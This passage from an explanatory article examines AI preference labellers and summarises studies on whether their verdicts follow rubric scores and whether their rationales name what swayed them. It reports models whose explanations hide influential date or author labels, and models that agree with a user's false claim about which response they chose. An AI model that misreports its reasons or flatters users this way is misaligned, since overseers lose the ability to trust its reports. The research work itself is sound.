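Some developers train the labeller itself, producing a generative reward model. In a common version, the model writes its reasoning and names a winner, and training rewards it when the winner matches an existing label. This encourages reasoning that helps the model reach the expected verdict, so the reasoning may well influence the verdict. But it doesn't directly encourage the model to report everything that influenced it. If the annotator chose the short egg response for its brevity, a rationale about storage times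 that picks the same response earns the same reward as one about brevity. Developers can also train on reasons that people wrote, but those may not reflect why people chose a response either.

### Do verdicts follow from the labeller's own scores?

If an AI labeller scores two responses on several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, researchers can check whether the verdict fits the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and briefly justified its assessment on each criterion. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

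The researchers looked for the weights that best predict the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here the β terms are the weights and ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact, and used the better result. They call the share of the variation in verdicts that the scores predict "schematic adherence". The remaining, unexplained share would be 0% if the formula reproduced every verdict and 100% if it did no better than always guessing the average.

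| Judge | Share of variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The percentages alone don't establish Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that many popular judges fail to apply rubrics as instructed, or the further claim that *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) makes, that the unexplained part comes from factors outside the rubric. When the researchers couldn't extract a score from a judge's output, they recorded "no preference", which could artificially break the link between scores and verdict. This happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's criterion scores, depending on the setup, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. The 26.2%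 is therefore the most trustworthy figure in the table, and the DeepSeek figures are the least.

The instructions also invite the judge to change the weights from question to question, while the formula uses the same weights throughout. For example, a judge's verdict might equal its correctness score on half the questions and its style score on the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, the best single formula gives each criterion a weight of one half and leaves 50% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, even though every verdict exactly matches one of the scores.

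This objection is much weaker if the criterion scores rise and fall together, because the choice of weights then hardly matters. Feuer and colleagues report correlations between criteria that often exceed 0.93. If the correlations are that high across individual comparisons, the imaginary judge would leave only about 3.5% unexplained, and changing weights could not account for most of the figures in the table. But if they are that high only after averaging over many questions, changing weights could still explain a good deal.

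High correlations between the five scores are themselves a problem for anyone reading the scores as reasons. A judge that rates a response highly overall may give it high scores on every criterion, so that all five reflect the same general impression. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and people show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, measured how strongly scores were correlated across criteria after accounting for differences in essay quality. The average correlation for 12 AI judges was 0.264. For trained human raters, correlations were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, so the AI average was close to the higher human figure.

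An earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), looked at which criteria predict the overall result. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Each model's scores were averaged over many questions, so they can't show that style decided any particular verdict. Most of the tested models also had nearly identical safety scores, which makes it hard to tell how much safety would have counted if they had differed.

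The same study includes an experiment, which is better evidence about causes. The researchers altered the top-scoring model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the responses lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge was clearly sensitive to tone and length, but it is less clear that it gave them more weight than factual accuracy, because the changes weren't equally large. A sarcastic rewrite affects nearly every sentence, and compression may remove useful content. A judge also can't penalise a false statement that it doesn't detect.

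### What researchers can save, and what they lose with the model

Researchers can save an AI labeller's exact input, including the order of the responses and the principle drawn, but they have no comparable record of what a human annotator had in mind. They can also save the AI labeller's probabilities, if the provider makes them available, and rerun the comparison.

Repeat runs show how much of a verdict is chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when the judges generated text with the usual amount of randomness. About 28% of the questions were much less stable and needed 15 or more runs for a reliable result. If a labeller picks A in eight runs out of ten, a rationale from one run can't fully explain that run's verdict. People aren't necessarily more consistent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that AI judges were more consistent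 with themselves than human experts on a matched test, and far more consistent than crowdworkers.

Rerunning a comparison requires the same model, and Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because the PaLM 2 models that Google offers can change. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers to 600 questions were right. Accuracy changed little across the designs they tried, but switching models shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. A replacement labeller might therefore agree with the old one on most clear cases but judge borderline answers differently.

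Researchers who use an open model such as GPT-OSS-20B can keep a copy and test it for as long as they have a computer that can run it. If a provider withdraws a commercial model, researchers still have its labels and rationales but can no longer test it on edited responses, whereas they might still be able to find and question a human annotator.

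## Whether an AI labeller's stated reasons name what moved its verdict

Researchers can check an AI labeller's rationale by adding a cue to the comparison. A cue is information that should not affect the verdict. They run the labeller, change only the cue, and run it again. If the verdict changes, the cue caused the change, and the researchers can see whether the rationale mentions the cue.

In the egg question, the cue could be a line stating that response A dates from 1950 and response B from 2025. Suppose a labeller picks A without this line but picks B with it, and writes that B "covers storage in more detail". That reason is plausible, because B has five bullet points about containers, but B had the same bullet points when it lost. The rationale isn't faithful, because it omits the line that changed the verdict. If the labeller had picked A both times, leaving out the dates wouldn't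 show that its rationale was unfaithful, since the dates may not have affected its choice.

The best-known tests of this kind used questions with a correct answer rather than preference labels. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) biased models towards particular answers, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) put hints about the answer in the prompt. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models in Turpin's study generally rationalised their answers without mentioning the bias, and those in Chen's used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Chen's result is especially relevant to labellers that reason before giving a verdict, because it shows that reasoning written before an answer can also leave out what affected the answer.

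### Labels for date and author

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the test to two AI labellers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The labellers compared 100 pairs of human-written answers from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of human-written short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, the researchers added two invented sentences about where the texts came from. Some of these sentences dated a text to 1950 or 2025, and others attributed it to a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source.

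Each labeller judged every pair twice, with the texts in the same order and the labels swapped. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, so a verdict should change only if the labels changed it. The table shows the results for dates.

| Texts | Labeller | Chose the first text when it was "new" | Chose the first text when it was "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | GPT-4o | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
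| Explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Author labels mostly had smaller effects. The largest was on Gemini, which chose the first of two stories 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. GPT-4o favoured explanations by an "expert" over those from an "unknown source" by 18 points. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the labellers most favour responses attributed to experts, then those attributed to other humans, then language models, then unknown sources.

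None of the rationales mentioned a label. They cited qualities of the text instead, such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

### How much follows from the silence

The 30-point difference is a net figure. If GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs under one set of labels and in 42 under the other, at least 30 verdicts changed. As many as 86 could have changed, 58 towards the newer label and 28 towards the older, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they report these net differences, which can be much smaller.

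Some evidence suggests that labels also affected verdicts in ways the net figure misses. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 57% of the time on average across the two date conditions, but 43% when the same pairs were labelled "human" and "language model". A simple preference for one label should leave this average roughly unchanged, since each text gets each label once. The researchers report no results for unlabelled texts, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o favoured "2025" or avoided "1950". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) includes blind and placebo conditions in a similar set of tests.

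With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts may be noise. A net shift of four points could come from just four verdicts changing, all in the same direction. If each was equally likely to go either way, all four would agree one time in eight. Five changes would all agree one time in sixteen, which is still more often than the usual threshold of one in twenty. If some verdicts moved the other way, the evidence is weaker still. Seven of the 17 shifts in the study are five points or smaller, so none of these is statistically significant by itself. They include all four comparisons between "language model" and "unknown source". Those four shifts go in the same direction, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but this is still the least certain step in the ranking. The 30-point shift is much less likely to be noise. Even if 86 verdicts changed, its 95% confidence interval would run from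 about 13 to 47 points.

GPT-4o wrote 200 rationales for the dated explanations, two for each pair, and none mentions the date. Many may be right to omit it, because the date may not have affected the verdict. But on 30 pairs the verdict changed with the date labels, so at least one of the two verdicts on each pair must differ from the one GPT-4o would have given without labels. The labels therefore altered at least 30 verdicts, and the rationales for those verdicts don't mention the dates.

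GPT-4o's preference for newer explanations could be reasonable, since an answer about medicine or computers from 1950 is probably out of date and the labeller was instructed to consider correctness. But that makes its failure to mention the date harder to justify, because the date would have been a valid reason. Correctness also doesn't explain why GPT-4o preferred newer stories.

A better objection is that the researchers asked GPT-4o to justify its verdict. They requested the number of the better response, then a brief explanation of why it is better. Being written in 2025 doesn't justify preferring a story, so GPT-4o could follow the instructions perfectly by naming a real strength of the story it had chosen. The explanation also came after the verdict, too late to influence it. The experiment shows that a researcher who assumes such explanations name what caused the verdict will sometimes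 be wrong. But it didn't test whether GPT-4o would deny the date's influence if asked directly, as nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers denied the influence of position. Researchers could test this by adding one question per pair.

### Labellers that do mention the cue

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six labellers and more kinds of label, found, however, that two of the labellers often mentioned dates when they compared explanations. For five of the labellers, the table shows the net shift towards the newer text and the share of rationales that referred to the date. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the date, although its choices between stories shifted by 71 points.

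| Labeller | Explanations: shift | Explanations: mention the date | Stories: shift | Stories: mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The dates moved the verdicts of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B about as much for stories as for explanations, but 57% of its rationales mentioned them for explanations and only 5% did for stories. Google's Gemma 3 shows the same pattern. A likely reason is that recency is an acceptable argument for preferring a factual answer but hard to defend as a reason to prefer a story. If so, these labellers mention an influence when it would also serve as a justification. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts much the same of people.

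The share of rationales that mention a cue is hard to interpret when it isn't zero. About 114 of Qwen's 200 rationales about dated explanations mentioned the date, and the dates changed at least 32 of its verdicts. The published figures don't link mentions to changed verdicts, so the rationales for those changed verdicts may all have mentioned the date, or hardly any may have. Counting mentions only where the verdict changed would solve this.

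For the largest effect in the study, the figures show that most rationales for altered verdicts left out what had altered them. When the labels attributed one story to an "educated" author and the other to an "uneducated" one, Qwen's choices shifted by 74 points, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. That is about 26 rationales out of 200, while the labels altered at least 74 verdicts. Even if every mention belonged to an altered verdict, at least 48 of those 74 rationales did not mention education.

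A labeller can also mention a cue that had no clear effect. When the labels described authors as Black or White, Qwen referred to ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for explanations and Gemma in 25%, although their net shifts were only −3 and 0 points. The labels may have moved individual verdicts in both directions, or the labellers may have mentioned ethnicity without using it. A rationale that gives ethnicity as a reason when it made no difference is as unfaithful as one that hides an influence, so a higher rate of mentions is not always better. A simple count of mentions also doesn't separate such rationales from those that mention ethnicity only to set it aside.

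All six labellers are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The small effects are also imprecise. For example, GPT-4o's preference for explanations by a "human" over those by a "language model" is 4 points in the first paper and 6 in the second.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu also tested fifteen language models with a version of the response swap used on human annotators. Each model read two responses to a prompt from Anthropic's public dataset, chose one and explained why. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. The model's original answer remained in the conversation.

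Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement about which response they had preferred at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was stronger because it addressed the request directly and stayed focused. Both explanations are fluent, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

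Wu then repeated the experiment but had the model give only the letter of its choice in its first answer. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu had removed this model's private reasoning in both versions, so the difference was whether the conversation contained its written justification. Wu concludes that models detect the false statement by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves.

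The result for DeepSeek-R1 is not typical. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six rejected the false statement almost every time in both versions. Wu suggests that these six reread the original responses, but they could also have used the letter, which was still in the conversation.

Either way, the experiment mainly tests whether a model uses the record of its choice. A model can catch the error by comparing "you preferred B" with the "A" a few lines above. It could do so even if the date of the response had determined its choice and it could not report this. A model that misses the error might still be able to describe its usual preferences accurately. The same limitation applies to the human version.

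A model may also defend the wrong response to go along with the user, even if it noticed the error. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received this condition as intended, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu classed a preference as weak when the model had disagreed with the dataset's human label, which is a poor measure of how close the decision was for the model.

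### Models that report their weights

The best evidence in favour of AI self-reports comes from an experiment with preferences that researchers had installed themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth was always choosing between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each category differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave every character a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

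score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

The w terms are the weights and the x terms are the option's attributes, rescaled to be comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two attributes, that Macbeth gives quiet a weight of 60 and natural light a weight of −40. A condo with 0.9 for quiet and 0.8 for light scores 54 − 32 = 22. A noisier, darker one with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26, so Macbeth chooses it. Most people would choose the first, so a model can't predict Macbeth's weights from common sense.

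During training, the models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then gave them new choices and estimated the weights that best explained the results, a method psychologists use on people and call policy capturing. The estimates were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers also asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute when choosing for a character. They asked in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out the answer by looking back at their earlier choices.

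| Comparison with the weights that explain the models' choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed weights, reports from the original model without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Installed weights, reports from the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

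For the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The improvement carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had installed. This last result is the most relevant to an AI labeller, whose preferences usually emerge from training without anyone specifying them. But it is also the result for which guessing is hardest to rule out, because the models' idea of what Jean Valjean wants in a cereal probably comes from common sense, which would also help them guess what to report.

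Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights that explain their choices, and people did worse in other studies. The models came close to that, at 0.74 and 0.75, but only after practice with the correct answers. Before practice, their correlation was 0.54, so their reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, compared with 64% for the best human result.

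The human and model tests differed in ways that could have helped either side. A person can score well by describing what most people would want, and the random weights removed that shortcut for the models. But the models' weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, and a high correlation is easier to get when the true values vary widely. If nearly all people want larger, quieter and cheaper homes, they would have to get finer differences right to score as well. A fair test would give people and models the same options and compare both with an outsider's guesses.

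A model can also have a preference without reporting it accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the design with Qwen3, a family of open models. Partway through training, the weights that explained the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights the training was meant to install, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After further training on choices alone, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate, and two ended up with reports worse than random guesses.

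Because the models are open, Atkinson and colleagues could look inside them for differences between accurate and inaccurate reporters. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They studied 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that had learned the same character's preferences. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, it still contributed most to reporting, but layer 49 contributed most to choosing. The contributions to the two tasks were also more similar in accurate reporters, which averaged 0.34 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

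In any test that compares a model's reports with its choices, the two can match by coincidence or because training taught the model to describe itself that way. Evidence that the reports and choices depend on the same parts of the network makes it more likely that the preference itself produces the report. So far, the method for finding this evidence works only in a narrow setting with artificial preferences. It also requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't usually provide for their leading models.

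As with annotators, an accurate report of weights describes a general tendency rather than a single verdict. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit *Self-Interpretability* with strong controls against guessing. But they note, as do Plunkett and colleagues, that the models may be reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as it happens.

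There is weaker evidence that models can monitor their internal states as they occur. Earlier research found that Anthropic's models could sometimes detect when a researcher had altered their internal activations. Singh and colleagues gave four open models a harder test, in which some prompts used only ordinary text to push the model towards a concept. The models often reported these cases as internal alterations, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They may be able to detect that something is unusual without identifying the cause.

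The accurate reports of weights are consistent with the failure to mention dates, because the experiments asked for different things. Plunkett and colleagues listed the five attributes and asked for a number for each, so GPT-4o had to say how much ceiling height counted. In the cue experiments, the same model could leave influences out. An AI labeller may therefore be able to report an influence that it doesn't mention unprompted, and a form that asks about the date might reveal more than a request for a brief explanation. But researchers would first have to suspect that the date mattered, and the models in *Self-Interpretability* had learned their weights from thousands of examples in which only those five attributes counted.

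### A true reason that wouldn't change the verdict

A rationale can name a real cause of a verdict and still fail a test in which researchers remove that cause, because each of several causes may be enough to produce the verdict without the others. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured this problem in a setting where all the causes are known. Twenty language models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were given the rules of a system and explained why it had turned down a request for housing, food assistance, student aid or access to a computer system. Their scores reflect how well they read rules, not how well they explain their own verdicts.

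In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above $100,000 and a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies it. A model's explanation for the refusal is that the assets are too high, which is true. The family reduces its assets and applies again, but is refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from each set of facts that is sufficient for refusal. Citing a single fact is enough only if every sufficient set contains it, so it always fails when the sets have nothing in common, as with the assets and the home.

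Models gave 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal that had several. In 37% of these cases, an applicant who acted on the explanation would have been refused again. Frontier models gave useful explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, and the smallest open models did so for 23% to 70%. The frontier average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

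Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the problem. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. These ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62. When Arunkumar asked instead whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, the AUC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

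The same structure can mislead a researcher who tests an AI labeller by editing responses. Suppose response B in the egg question loses because it gives the wrong storage time, but would also have lost because of the compliment. The labeller cites the storage time. The researcher corrects it, B loses again, and the rationale looks unfaithful although it named a real cause. If the labeller's probabilities are available, the researcher may see the correction's effect there, for instance as a fall in A's chance of winning from 95% to 80%. The opposite test, adding the wrong storage time to an otherwise good response, would also help.

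Asking for more reasons also helps, at least with rule systems. An instruction to name every rule behind the refusal raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the fourteen open models that had room to improve. The explanations also became longer, and for most of the small models a larger share of the cited facts had nothing to do with the refusal. With an AI labeller, researchers could ask for every reason that counted against B, remove them all from B and rerun the comparison. If B still loses, something the labeller didn't list is enough to produce the verdict.

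## Comparing AI labellers' reasons with human reasons

An AI labeller can agree with an annotator's choice for different reasons. In the egg question, the annotator might pick response A because a week is the correct storage time, while the model picks A because it has no bullet points. Researchers who check only whether the choices match would mark the model as correct.

Besides adding a cue to test an AI labeller's reasons against its own behaviour, researchers can compare those reasons with the ones people wrote about the same responses. Two teams did this in 2026 using HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset for which Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected short written justifications.

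### Scoring a model against a human checklist

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called rationale consistency. The team, based mainly at Alibaba, took 1,000 comparisons from the dataset, 250 each from coding, science, general and multilingual prompts. They then used GPT-5 to combine the annotators' comments on each comparison into a list of separate points. They instructed it to keep specific faults in the responses and to drop vague remarks, subjective statements, duplicates and contradictions. The lists have three to seven points each, with an average of 4.37.

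The model being tested lists its own reasons, starting with the most important, and then gives a verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, matches the two lists. It gives each human point a score from 0, if the model's list misses it or covers it too vaguely, to 1, if the list covers it fully. Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human point, which stops a broad reason from earning credit for several. The formula is

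rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

Here N is the number of comparisons, Hₖ is the number of human points for comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching. Wang and colleagues call the matching procedure MetaJudge.

In one example, a user wants ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose it.

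| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

The score is 75% for o3 and 0% for o3-mini. o3-mini credited B for its emoji, clear labels and heading, including the heading's claim that the ads were "Under 100 Characters", but did not mention their actual length.

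Wang and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. AI safety researchers normally use the phrase for a model that hides its real goals from its developers during training, but this paper's test does not involve hidden goals.

The scores also make the human reasons in the example look more solid than they are. All four of A's ads are under 100 characters without their hashtags, but three exceed the limit with them. If the user meant 100 words, the four ads combined are within the limit. So o3 got part of its score by interpreting an ambiguous request the same way the annotators did.

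The fourth point criticizes B, the response that won, so it can't be why the annotators preferred B. The checklist lists faults in both responses, which aren't quite the same as reasons for the choice. It includes no praise, so if an annotator prefers the short egg response because it is direct, her reason may not appear on it.

### Two measures with very different results

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models for rationale consistency, and the best scored only about 0.4. Some models with similar accuracy had very different scores. For example, o3 and o3-mini agreed with the human labels about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy.

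These differences seem fairly stable. Scores were almost the same when DeepSeek-R1 matched the lists instead of Qwen3 Plus. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative writing comparisons with a different group of annotators, with a correlation of 0.85. Models released since then may score higher.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a less demanding test. It measured how many of a model's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive point, which the paper calls "spurious correctness". Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into a reference explanation, then judged whether the model's rationale identified the main reason given in that explanation. The table shows some results for HelpSteer3.

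| Model | Agrees with the human label | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, trained as a judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Another dataset, PPE-Preference, contains no human explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro looked at the winning response and wrote a justification for it. The test therefore compared the models' reasons with Gemini's. Gemini agreed with the human labels only 62.7% of the time, less than most of the other models, yet just 1.6% of its correct verdicts had mismatched reasons. That result deserves little weight, because Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches.

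GPT-5 was among the strongest models in both studies. Lai and colleagues found that its reasons matched the annotators' reasons in 88% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, whereas no model in the other study recovered much more than 40% of the human points. The studies used the same annotators' comments but measured agreement differently. A model can identify the main reason for a preference and still miss most of the other faults that three people noticed. A rationale consistency of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the model was wrong about the main reason in 60% of cases.

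### How well would another person do?

Whether 0.4 is low depends on how well people recover each other's reasons, which neither paper reports. The best models would be close to human performance if a second annotator scored 0.45, but far from it if she scored 0.9.

Both teams checked some of their work by hand. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 checklists and found that they reflected the annotators' comments. Lai and colleagues had people repeat 53 of Gemini's matching decisions and found close agreement, with a score of 0.90 where 1 is perfect. These checks support the methods for building and matching explanations, but they don't measure how often two annotators would give the same explanation.

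Even the people who supplied the points might not score well. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The checklist has three criticisms of the first response:

- It suggests without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, may have called himself "mesmerized" by her.
- It doesn't clearly reject the hypnosis claim.
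- It wanders into a discussion of metaphors.

In the comments printed in the paper, one annotator makes only the first point, another makes the first and third, and the remaining annotator arguably makes the second. On that reading, each annotator would cover an average of 44% of their own combined list. This is a single comparison, but any list that merges three people's observations will tend to be longer than one person's.

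Researchers could find the missing figure by building a checklist from two annotators' comments and scoring the third annotator against it. HelpSteer3 includes the individual comments, so this wouldn't require new data.

Better evidence that people explain themselves in consistently different ways comes from a different task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each annotator explained every decision. Agreement between any two annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

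Chen and colleagues then trained a program to guess which annotator had given a label and explanation. They converted each label and explanation into an embedding and removed as much of the influence of the sentences themselves as they could. From a single explanation, the program picked the right person 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Each annotator evidently had habits that were much easier to detect across many explanations than in one.

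Some of these habits are only stylistic. One annotator wrote the longest explanations and another used the first person most. A program that used only features of the writing, such as length and sentence count, was right 50.2% of the time. MetaJudge is supposed to ignore wording, so these percentages can't replace the missing comparison between annotators.

Annotators can also differ in how they use the same evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of two people who notice that the sentences share many words. One concludes from this that the second sentence follows from the first, while the other points to information in the second sentence that the first doesn't support. A merged checklist handles this kind of difference badly because GPT-5 was told to leave out contradictory statements.

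Chen and colleagues train a separate model to imitate each annotator. During training, they treat the other annotators' explanations as valid but less typical of that person. If researchers did this with preference labels, the AI labeller would at least be matching reasons that one person had given.

### Human reasons may not be the labeller's reasons

Rationale consistency measures whether a model's reasons resemble what people wrote, so it can't show whether those reasons are faithful. In the advertising example, o3-mini may have chosen B for its emoji and clear labels, in which case its rationale was faithful even though it scored 0%. o3 may have been influenced by B's headings while citing the missing product name. Researchers would have to change these features and run the models again to find out.

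Researchers can learn more about what a labeller rewards from a rationale that gives its real reasons, even bad ones, than from one that gives good reasons it didn't use. If the account o3-mini gives is accurate, researchers can use it to predict that a chatbot trained on o3-mini's verdicts will probably use more emoji.

Wang and colleagues' instructions for training a labeller ask the model to predict which response human experts will favour and to list reasons for its assessment. This makes the model more likely to borrow its reasons from human annotators, since it could do well by learning what they tend to write about. The annotators' own accounts may also be confabulated, in which case the model would be credited for repeating a reason that explained neither its choice nor theirs.

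The score also gives no credit for a valid reason that isn't on the checklist, so such a reason counts the same as an invented fault. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 criticised the first response for turning to Geoffrey Howe without considering Douglas Hurd, whom the user probably had in mind. The annotators' comments mentioned that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the checklist left this out as extraneous. GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other reasons covered all three points on the checklist. But a model limited to five reasons can lose marks by using some of them on valid points that nobody recorded.

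Lai and colleagues accept that the same preference can have several valid reasons. They argue that this matters little in practice, because strong models rarely miss the reference explanation, which suggests that the reasons are fairly objective. But the strong models may also agree because they learned from similar data and have similar habits. The reference explanations can't show which is the case, since another strong model wrote them.

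### Does training on reasons produce better labellers?

One reply to these objections is that AI labellers are more useful when their reasons match human reasons, whether or not those reasons are faithful. To test this, both teams trained one labeller on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons.

In Wang and colleagues' version, the labeller gets no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right one, the reward depends on how many of the human points it recovers and how early it lists them. Suppose the human list has two points and the labeller gives three reasons. If the first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Here 1/1 means that the first reason matches, and 2/3 is the share of matches among the first three reasons. If the second and third reasons match instead, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58.

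Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while training on reasons as well raised it to 37%. Most of this gain didn't carry over to the creative writing test, where the score went from 24% to 17% with verdicts alone and to 25% with both. Some of the gain may have come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators usually comment on. In both tests, though, adding reasons prevented the decline seen with verdicts alone.

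The reasons also became less informative when the model was rewarded only for its verdicts. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues think the model often picks a winner first and then looks for something to praise. When the reward also covered reasons, this kind of praise almost vanished, as we would expect, since the checklists contain only faults.

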